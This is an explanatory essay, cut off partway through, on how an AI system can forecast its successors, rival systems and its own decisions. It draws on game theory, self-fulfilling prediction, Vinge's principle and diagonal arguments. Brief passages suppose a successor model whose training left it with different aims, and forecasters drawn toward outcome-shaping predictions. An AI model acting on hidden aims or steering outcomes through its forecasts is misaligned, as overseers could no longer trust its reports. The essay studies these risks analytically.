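# How AI systems can forecast their own successors and rivals, and why such forecasts refer back to the forecaster

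## What does it mean for an AI system to forecast its successors and rivals?

An AI system that plans months ahead needs to forecast other decision-makers, including later versions of itself and competing systems from other developers. Unlike the weather, a competing system may learn of a forecast about it and change course. A later version of the system may know methods that the present version has never encountered. When the system forecasts its own next decision, the same reasoning produces both the forecast and the decision. Game theorists, logicians and philosophers studied parts of this problem long before there were AI systems to apply it to, usually with people, firms or idealised programs as their examples.

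### A research plan for a system still in training

Suppose a company uses an AI system, A, to plan its research. On 1 December, A has to choose whether to spend the coming quarter's computing budget on better training data or on a new architecture (the basic design of the network). A will then run small trials for two weeks, after which it can confirm its choice or switch. A newer version of A, now in training, will take over in January and carry out the plan. At a competing company, another system, B, faces the same choice and also has a newer version on the way.

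In mid-December, A has to decide whether to start the data line, which pays off slowly and is worth starting only if A will stay with it after a mediocre trial. A could estimate the chance of that from its record in similar situations, as an outsider would. But A also decides whether it stays. If it expects to give up too early, it can resolve now to hold on or choose the architecture line instead, and either choice changes the behavior it was forecasting.

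A has reason to think the January version will be the better researcher, which makes its choices hard to predict. If A could name in advance every experiment the newer version will choose, A would already be as good at choosing experiments. This is the idea behind Vinge's principle, that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one in a domain too complex for perfect play. A may still be fairly sure that the newer version will get more out of the data line than A would, and can plan on that basis, though how much long-range planning this allows is debatable. A also needs some view of what the newer version will be trying to achieve. The newer version could drop the plan because it sees a better one or because its training has left it with different aims, and in December A may be unable to tell these cases apart.

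B matters because two companies that release the same improvement at the same time each gain less from it. Suppose a line of work is worth 10 to a company that pursues it alone and 4 to each company if both pursue it. A would benefit from knowing B's choice before making its own, and B from knowing A's. Each has some basis for predicting the other, since both have learned from much the same published research and each can question the other's public versions. But A cannot treat B as fixed, because B may work out what A has concluded about it.

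### The terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and goals. A person, a firm or a program can be an agent, and calling a program one does not imply that it has experiences.

A *successor* is a later version of an agent. It can be the same program after more thought or learning, a modified program, or a new system that the agent helped to build. A in mid-December, with two weeks of trial results, is therefore already a successor of A on 1 December. The two have about the same ability, so forecasting one's own later decisions is a different problem from forecasting a more capable mind.

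A *rival* is another agent whose choices affect the first agent's results and who may be forecasting the first agent in turn. Rivals need not be enemies. A and B, for example, would both gain from keeping out of each other's way.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If A thinks it fairly likely that B will work on data, A's credence in that might be 0.7. *Calibration* is how well credences match frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.7 turn out true. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

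The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. A has a credence of 0.7 that B works on data, so A's expected utility is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 from the data line and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 from the architecture line. A *best response* is an action with the highest expected utility given what the agent believes the others will do, so A's best response here is architecture.

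If B follows this reasoning, though, it will expect A to choose architecture and will certainly choose data, so A's credence of 0.7 is too low. A *fixed point* is a forecast that remains correct after everyone, including the forecaster, has reacted to it. "A works on architecture and B on data" is a fixed point, because either system would drop from 10 to 4 by switching. So is the reverse assignment. The payoffs don't favour either one, so two capable systems that fully understand the situation can still end up on the same line of work because each expected the other to choose differently.

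A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin to choose between data and architecture. If both systems toss fair coins, each can expect only 7, compared with 10 in either of the stable arrangements that involve no randomness. Some games, however, have no such arrangement.

### Matching pennies

The simplest of these games is matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match, the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. (In many textbooks the loser gets −1 instead, which changes the totals but not the best way to play.) Each cell below lists the matcher's payoff first.

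| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matcher plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose someone announces a forecast that the mismatcher will play heads with probability *q*. If the matcher believes it, the matcher's expected utility is *q* for heads and 1 − *q* for tails, so the matcher plays heads when *q* is above one half. The mismatcher can work this out and plays tails, which makes the forecast wrong. When *q* is below one half, the matcher plays tails and the mismatcher plays heads, so the forecast is wrong again.

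Only *q* = ½ stays correct when the players respond to it. The matcher then wins half the time with either side of the coin, so has no reason to prefer one. If the matcher also tosses fairly, the same is true for the mismatcher. The game's only fixed point is for both to toss fair coins. This is an odd sort of success for a forecaster, because the forecast "heads with probability one half" is perfectly calibrated but neither player can use it to win more coins.

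The research case becomes this game if we change B's company to a follower that profits most from copying whatever A's company works on, while A's company still profits most from being the only one working on its topic. B is then the matcher and A the mismatcher, so any regularity in A's planning that B can detect puts A at a disadvantage.

### Not having the facts, and not having worked them out

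An agent can fail to know something for two different reasons. One is *empirical uncertainty*, which is not knowing a fact because observations are missing. A weather forecaster can't observe tomorrow's weather today, so they give rain a credence between 0 and 1, and better instruments would move that credence closer to the truth.

*Computational uncertainty*, also known as logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. For example, the definition of pi determines the digit 10<sup>100</sup> places after the decimal point, so anyone who knows the definition has all the information needed to find that digit. Yet no existing computer could reach it, and a sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of one tenth. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires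 an agent that is certain of some premises to be equally certain of everything that follows from them.

Forecasts about programs involve a good deal of computational uncertainty. If the developers gave A the complete code and parameters of the January version, along with every input it will receive, A would lack no facts, but it might still have no faster way to determine what that version will do than to run it. Similarly, once the trial results are in, A has everything it needs to predict its own mid-December decision except the finished calculation. A's uncertainty about B is largely empirical, because A has never seen B's parameters. But more observation would not remove all of it, because part of what A is trying to predict about B depends on what B predicts A will do, and A has not yet decided.

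### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, the case of A and B would have been hypothetical. By 2026, at least one leading developer was using its current systems for much of the work on its next ones, so the current systems were making choices that their successors would inherit. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They are mostly self-reported and describe work done under human supervision.

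In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track, among other things, how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at Anthropic as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At this level, the system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above level 3, where the system does large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area at level 5. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

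To estimate the 26%, Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how much of each task AI carried out, and had a separate Claude model assign the automation levels, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figure is therefore Claude's estimate of Claude's share, and any tendency of the models to overrate or underrate their own work biases it.

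Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, bears more directly on the choice that A faces. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and people still choose the problems. The company also tested a small part of that judgement, using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, against 51% for the older Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A system that picks the whole research plan, as A does,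 is thus still some way ahead of the company's current practice.

The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Rodriguez gives the main estimates in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own successors unaided). METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

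If the estimates are roughly right, each generation shortens the wait for the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, perhaps tenfold, because they also depend on computing power, which has not sped up to match. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

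Anthropic's reasons for the redactions include concern about rivals. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them partly on commercial grounds and partly because the details could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster".

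## How does uncertainty about a mind differ from uncertainty about the rest of the world?

Storms, rivers and bouncing balls are also hard to forecast far ahead, so difficulty alone doesn't set minds apart. Comparing why forecasts fail is more useful, because the reason determines whether better instruments, more computing time or neither would help.

### Chaos

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. The research group AI Impacts calculated how fast this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with a gap *L* of 5 cm between each pair. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible. Anyone who knew the starting point exactly could draw the whole path with a straightedge and compass.

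If the player's aim is off by a small distance *d*, though, the ball strikes a part of the curved disk that tilts differently, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this error, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time it reaches the next disk, the ball is off course by at least 2*L*/*R* × *d*, which is 5*d*. Each further bounce multiplies the error by about five.

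An initial error of 10<sup>-10</sup> m, roughly the width of an atom, therefore grows by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup> (about 244 million) over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the forecaster already knows the rules and lacks only a precise enough measurement. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics limits precision to around the width of an atom. AI Impacts grants that a superintelligence with very good cameras might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce, but it would reach the same limit soon afterwards. Skilled players of real pinball mostly avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp, where its path is predictable.

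Uncertainty about the ball's path is empirical and very hard to reduce. But the path doesn't depend on how clever the forecaster is or what the forecaster announces, whereas a mind's behavior can depend on either.

### Superior ability

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the idea in a letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The author would have had to think of the character's plans in order to write them. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the letter.

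Vinge's principle generalizes this, and the standard argument for it comes from chess. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played those moves against Kasparov themselves, but they were nowhere near good enough at chess to do that. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

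*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this as an impossibility result for superintelligent systems. The argument shows only that a weaker player cannot predict *all* of a stronger player's moves, which is less than people sometimes take from it. A club player can still predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as an obvious recapture, as long as the moves they get wrong matter enough to account for the whole difference in strength.

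The principle also requires a domain too complex for anyone to play perfectly. A child who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play perfectly, so no intelligence can do better than draw against that child. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes this point and adds that an agent worse than its observer overall can still be unpredictable if it searches for solutions where the observer doesn't look. Being surprised by a program is therefore weak evidence that the program is smarter.

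Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had reason to think it often would. Being unsure of a capable agent's next action while being fairly sure of the result is called Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town.

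Yudkowsky is confident because he believes his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently, and knows the city. System A needs similar beliefs about the January version. The belief about aims is the hardest to justify, since A has nothing like the rules of chess, which define winning. If the newer version has different aims, its greater ability makes the outcome A wants less likely.

A forecaster can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Someone who dug up an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Arbital uses this example to show that an observer can be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. A could similarly expect its successor to want enough computing power under a wide range of possible goals.

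A could also learn only so much from reading the newer version's plans. A person in the eleventh century might understand a scheme for cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it relies on facts that nobody knew yet. If the January version's methods similarly rely on facts that A does not know, A would be unable to judge a plan even after reading all of it.

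### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty is more than ignorance, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose an observer who knows only the rules of chess gives each legal move a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice whenever there are 20 legal moves, as there are on White's first turn. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since Deep Blue plays exactly one of the 20 moves each time, so one in every 20 predictions comes true.

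Suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. The observer would make the same forecast of the next move for both programs in every position, but should expect to lose badly to Deep Blue and have far better chances against RandomBlue.

A forecaster who knows the odds for every bounce in pinball can multiply them along each path to get the odds for where the ball ends up. Doing this with an observer's odds for Deep Blue's moves gives the wrong answer, because it describes a game against RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random according to those odds. The observer also believes that Deep Blue's choice depends on facts about the position that the observer has not worked out, and the list of odds omits this belief.

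This is also why a surprising move is a good sign when Deep Blue makes it and a bad sign when RandomBlue does. The flat 5% forecast makes every move equally surprising, so the example needs an observer who knows some chess. In one position, Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and the observer gives a 2% chance that the sacrifice leads to a forced win and a 98% chance that it only loses the queen. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that Deep Blue makes the sacrifice exactly when it wins. The observer then gives a 2% chance that Deep Blue will make it. RandomBlue draws its moves from the observer's forecast, so it also makes the sacrifice 2% of the time.

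If RandomBlue then plays the sacrifice, the observer learns only how the random draw came out. The move still has a 98% chance of being a blunder, so the observer still expects to win. If Deep Blue plays it, the observer's credence that the sacrifice wins rises from 2% to 100%, or slightly less for a real program, which makes mistakes. *Unpredictability of AI* suggests measuring unpredictability by *Bayesian surprise*, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. For beliefs about whether the sacrifice works, RandomBlue's move produces a surprise of zero, while Deep Blue's produces log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits.

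The inference depends on the observer being right about which program is playing. If A trusts the January version completely, it will treat every strange experiment as a sign of insight, including those that are mistakes. A therefore needs evidence of the January version's competence that doesn't come from the strange experiments.

Several readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predictable results with unpredictable steps are common. A pinball takes an unpredictable path and still falls into the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps the room at about 20°C, though nobody can say when it will switch the heating on. Another reader replied that the odds for each bounce of the pinball already imply where it will finish, whereas the odds for each of Kasparov's moves don't imply how the game will end. The thermostat is a better objection because it selects its actions to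 produce a result. Its switching is hard to predict only because it depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, and someone with those readings could easily work it out. An observer of Deep Blue can see the whole board, which is all the relevant information, and still can't easily predict its moves. Predictable results with unpredictable steps are therefore a mark of goal-directed systems in general, and superior ability adds a difficulty that more observation will not remove.

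*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines quantities that separate some of these cases. *Forward* uncertainty, H(S′ | S, A), is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome S′ given the agent's state S and action A. *Backward* uncertainty, H(S, A | S′), is the uncertainty about the state and action given the outcome. If a driver is equally likely to choose any of eight routes to the airport, the forward uncertainty is zero and the backward uncertainty is 3 bits, because arriving reveals nothing about the route. If a pinball is launched the same way every time and is equally likely to leave by any of eight exits, the forward uncertainty is 3 bits and the backward uncertainty is zero. But these quantities measure how often things happen, so they cannot distinguish a random action from one that takes too long to work out, which is the important distinction in Deep Blue's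 case.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

B's moves may well depend on what A predicts, if B finds out, whereas Deep Blue's did not depend on what a spectator had predicted. A forecast is *self-defeating* if announcing it makes it less likely to come true, and *self-fulfilling* if announcing it makes it more likely to. A forecast of severe flooding can lead a town to raise its dikes, and a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail.

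In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can allow for the reaction, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

Suppose an industry newsletter publishes a probability *p* that B's company will work on training data this quarter. Competitors who read a high figure prepare to follow the company into that work, which makes it less attractive. If the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6*p*, publishing 0.9 lowers it to 0.36. Correcting the forecast to 0.36 raises the true probability to 0.684, and publishing 0.684 lowers it to about 0.49. Each correction overshoots, but by 40% less than the one before. The forecasts converge on the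 solution of *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which is 0.5625. This forecast is a fixed point, because publishing it makes the true probability 0.5625.

A fixed point exists here because the reaction is smooth. On a graph with the published probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, a forecast is correct where the reaction curve meets the diagonal. Since no probability is less than 0 or more than 1, the curve can't start below the diagonal at the left edge or end above it at the right, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

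The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but does little to help the forecaster find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would need to know the entire reaction, including how far the audience will believe the forecast. If the newsletter's readers are sceptical and react half as strongly, the true probability becomes 0.9 − 0.3*p* and the correct forecast moves from 0.56 to 0.69. A correct forecast is also less certain to exist than the 1954 papers suggested. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that in a model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

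Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem, because more than one may be correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to are trackers. If depositors fully believe a forecaster, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of calm would each come true, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish.

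Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can even pull it away from the fixed point. A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. With the newsletter's reaction of 0.9 − 0.6*p*, the expected squared error is 0.9 − 2.4*p* + 2.2*p*<sup>2</sup>, which is lowest at *p* ≈ 0.545, where the true probability is about 0.573. The newsletter gets a slightly better score by publishing a figure it knows is too low, because this pushes the true probability further from 50:50 and makes the outcome easier to predict. The gain is tiny here (an expected error of 0.2455 against 0.2461), but stronger reactions can make it large. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises this problem for AI systems whose only job is to make predictions.

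A common remedy is to make forecasts conditional. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving one probability of disaster if nobody responds and another if people do. Both can be correct, and comparing them shows how much a response would achieve. This works well for floods and pandemics, where forecasters want people to respond. It helps less with a rival, because A needs to know what B will do after B has taken everything into account, and gains little from knowing what B would do if it ignored A.

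### A rival who acts below one half

The graph argument fails if the reaction curve has a gap. Suppose B enters a line of work exactly when the published probability of its entry is below 0.5, perhaps because it profits from being unexpected. If the newsletter publishes a number below 0.5, B enters, so the true probability is 1. If it publishes 0.5 or higher, B stays out and the true probability is 0, so no published number can be right. More data about B or a faster computer won't help, because B's rule is already fully known.

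The forecaster can do better by tossing a coin. Suppose the newsletter publishes a forecast of 0.49 if the coin lands heads and 0.51 if it lands tails, and B cannot see the coin before the forecast appears. The average forecast is 0.5, and B enters half the time, so the forecasts are right on average. But B always enters after 0.49 and never after 0.51, so each individual forecast is off by about a half.

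Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that the trick is very general. A forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that pass any fixed, finite list of tests, as long as tiny changes in the forecast don't affect the test results. This rules out a test that separates 0.49 from 0.51, if a gap that small counts as tiny. The method works however abruptly people react, and the forecaster doesn't need to know their reaction beforehand, which answers part of Palacio-Vera's complaint. But the forecaster has to learn from repeated trials, and halving the error takes about four times as many. A newsletter that makes thousands of similar forecasts could collect enough trials, but if B's decision comes up only once a quarter, A would need many years.

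Perdomo also shows that success by this standard can be worthless. In his example, the true probability is *p* + 0.01 when the forecast *p* is 0.5 or less, and *p* − 0.01 when it is more, so again no single forecast is right. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that varies smoothly with *p*, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could get. A forecaster who always announces 0 is wrong by a percentage point every time, but has an average squared error of only 0.01, because the announcement makes the event very unlikely. The second forecaster is more accurate because of this effect on events, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether anyone wanted the event to happen.

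A could avoid some of these problems by keeping its forecast secret, but B may be able to work out the forecast without seeing it, just as A is trying to work out B's. And if A forecasts its own mid-December decision, it can't hide that forecast from itself. This allows diagonal arguments, which are proofs that construct an agent that does the opposite of whatever a supposed perfect predictor outputs.

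### Where the line falls

Vinge's principle compares agents under the same limits on time and equipment. Those limits matter to one objection to treating minds as special, which is that a program is only a calculation. A reader of Arbital's page on the principle asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. In theory they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play, and over a thousand years for a three-minute move. Someone with that much time would no longer be the weaker player, because they could play the moves they had calculated.

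The objection does show that the uncertainty created by superior ability is computational, so unlimited computing power would remove it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about an agent's later self. If an agent knew every logical consequence of its beliefs, knowing that its future actions will be rational would be the same as knowing exactly what they will be. More computing power would not help with the rival that acts only when the published forecast is below one half. Its program would fit on one line and anyone can run it, but no published forecast would be correct. *Reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device, get around this kind of obstacle by answering at random in certain cases, as the newsletter did with its coin.

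Weak agents are usually easy to predict if they don't know what the forecaster expects. Once they know, a rule as simple as the one-line rival's is enough to make every fixed forecast wrong. An automatic flood barrier, which has no mind, would have the same effect on the forecaster's record if it closed whenever the official forecast of flooding went above 50%.

Markets and electorates also react to forecasts. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe some voters who move towards the party that leads in the polls and others who move towards the one that trails, though researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. But a crowd's total reaction tends to change smoothly with the forecast, which makes a correct forecast possible. Suppose many firms each enter a market when the published forecast of the share entering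 is below some threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is *p*, a share of 1 − *p* will enter, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct. No such forecast would be correct for one of these firms alone, as with the rival above. A planner that faces only one or two large competitors can't rely on this smoothing.

A forecaster with no model of itself could still run into these problems, so the line should not be drawn between the forecaster and the rest of the world. That would also group B with the weather. An agent's own decisions are special in one respect, since it always has access to its own forecast. But *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how the problems could arise without self-knowledge. Suppose an AI system makes predictions by revising a story about the future until every part of it is plausible. It knows that an important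 person is about to consult a second system with an excellent record. Any story in which the second system is wrong looks implausible, so the first system keeps revising until the second system's prediction matches the events that follow. The first system may end up at a self-fulfilling forecast without ever having considered its own influence. The author concedes in the discussion that this isn't certain to happen, but the mechanism needs only a trusted predictor whose predictions people act on.

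A more useful distinction is between inert things and things that are capable or reactive, both of which are matters of degree. A pinball is neither capable nor reactive. Deep Blue was highly capable but did not react to spectators' forecasts, so someone betting on its games could ignore the moves and look at its record. The newsletter's readers react to its forecasts but are no cleverer than the newsletter, which can look for a figure that will still be accurate after they react. B may be both capable and reactive, so A might have to find such a figure without being able to work out how B will react. A's own mid-December decision is an extreme case of reactivity, because A inevitably reads any forecast it makes about that decision.

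## Can an agent predict its own decisions?

Someone who has taken the same train to work for years can usually predict correctly which train they will take tomorrow. The impossibility proofs about self-prediction concern the stronger ability to predict one's own decisions with a guarantee of being right.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect predictor, P. Given the code of any program that answers yes or no, P runs for a finite time and then correctly outputs the answer that the program will give. A diagonal argument shows that P cannot exist:

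1. Write a program, C, that contains a copy of P and a copy of C's own code. (Programmers call the technique for including a program's own code *quining*.)
2. C runs P on C's own code and waits for the output.
3. If P outputs "yes", C answers "no". If P outputs "no", C answers "yes".
4. Whatever P predicts about C is therefore wrong, so P is not a perfect predictor.

C involves no randomness and, apart from its copy of P, needs only a few lines of code. The argument assumes that P's prediction reaches C before C has to answer, and that C can then do the opposite. It therefore rules out only a predictor that is always right and whose prediction always reaches its subject in time.

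A predictor that C cannot consult may still predict C correctly, by running P on C's code and reversing the result. Someone who runs C's code on a faster machine, without telling C the result, will also know C's answer before C gives it. If C chooses its answer by tossing a fair coin, a forecast of 50% stays correct even after C receives it. But no announced probability is correct if C behaves like the rival that entered only when the newsletter's forecast was below one half.

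Most agents don't want to defy predictions about themselves. A program at the other extreme from C runs P on its own code and does whatever P outputs, so P is always right. *Embedded Agency* points out that this gives the predictor a kind of control over the agent, because the predictor can choose which self-fulfilling prediction to announce. The agent can limit that control by choosing in advance how it will respond to each prediction, because its responses determine which predictions would be self-fulfilling.

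System A has to decide in mid-December whether to stay with the data line. Unlike C, it gains nothing from proving its own forecast wrong, so the diagonal argument doesn't prevent it from correctly forecasting that it will stay. The argument shows only that no method can guarantee correct forecasts for every possible agent.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Philosophers made earlier versions of this argument when debating determinism, the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Many people thought determinism implied that a predictor with enough information could foresee every human choice.

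According to Takács, Karl Popper argued against this in 1950 using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Popper began from the premise that a predicting machine is itself a physical system, so a complete prediction of the world would have to cover the machine's own future calculations.

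In *Man as a Mechanism*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay (1960) considered what the subject of a prediction can believe. He assumed that every change in a person's beliefs involves a change in the brain, and imagined a scientist who could calculate exactly what a brain will do. If the scientist writes down how fast a person is about to breathe, the person may breathe faster after reading the note. The scientist can allow for this by finding a fixed point, a figure that will be right once the person has read it. But if the note describes the part of the brain that will store the note's contents, believing the note changes what it describes. MacKay concluded that such a description could be valid for a detached observer, but that the person it describes would be wrong to believe it. He called this *logical indeterminacy*.

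A description of a person's brain can take account of its own presence, much as C contains its own code. MacKay therefore went too far in thinking that no description could allow for the change it causes in that part of the brain. In principle, a description can become accurate when its subject believes it. MacKay's argument does show that such a description may not exist, and none will exist for a person determined to act against it.

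Michael Scriven made that determination the centre of his argument. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong matters more to them than any difference between their options. Poker players and generals are often in this position. His theorem has three conditions:

- The subject chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them.
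- The subject is contrapredictive towards this predictor.
- The subject knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to make it.

Suppose the predictor's information were correct and implied that the subject will take a certain option. The subject would reach the same conclusion and take another option, making the conclusion false. The predictor's information therefore either contains an error or implies nothing about which option the subject will take.

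Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the subject can reconstruct it. Scriven thought this distinguished his result from the familiar observation that announcing a forecast can spoil it: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." His theorem matters for rivals such as A and B because they may be able to reconstruct each other's reasoning.

Scriven argued that a person could defy even a predictor who knew everything about him, and he supported this with an experiment that anyone can repeat. A guesser says aloud whether the subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024, so the subject has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing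 predictor would have made.

A subject cannot always defy its predictors, though. With three options, it can defeat two predictors who name different options by taking the third, but it cannot defeat three who between them name every option. Scriven also compares defiance with choosing at random. If a subject picks at random among *n* options, a predictor still guesses right one time in *n*. A subject that can reconstruct the prediction and choose something else avoids that risk. Its advantage over choosing at random is large with two options and small with 20.

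### Who finishes first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof, which needs both the predictor and the subject to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if the subject runs out of time, it never learns which prediction to defy. Scriven assumed that both could have enough computing capacity at once, but the amount each needs depends on how much the other has.

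Suppose a predictor and its subject each try to simulate the other. They cannot both finish, because each simulation would have to take more steps than the other. If the subject has time for a million steps before its deadline and the predictor has time for three million, the predictor can simulate the subject's whole calculation. The subject would need more than three million steps to reconstruct the prediction, so it runs out of time and falls back on another way of choosing, which the predictor has already simulated. If the subject has time for ten million steps instead, it can reconstruct the prediction and defy it.

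For every subject with limited capacity, there could be a predictor with enough capacity to predict it, and for every such predictor there could be a subject able to defy it. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that a single subject could defy every possible predictor. A subject with unlimited time could do that by waiting until the predictor had finished. But if the subject may be unlimited, the predictor may be too, and Lewis and Richardson argue that neither would ever stop calculating.

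Lewis and Richardson agreed with Scriven that the common suggestion of working out a prediction and then announcing the opposite does not rescue the predictor. However many times the predictor reverses itself, it must settle on a final prediction, and a subject with enough time will reconstruct that prediction and defy it.

Their reply makes the question one of resources rather than principle. If the newer version of B has several times A's computing power and knows how A works, it may be able to predict A even when A tries to avoid being predicted. An agent forecasting itself has no such advantage, because the predictor and the agent being predicted have the same computing power.

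### The cost of predicting oneself

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd turns this limit into a theorem about computing time. He assumes that decision-makers obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He considers only yes-or-no decisions. Without a deadline, Turing's halting problem applies, and no program can determine in every case whether a decision-maker will ever reach a decision. Lloyd therefore adds a time limit *T*, which may grow with the length of the problem, and counts a failure to answer by then as a "no".

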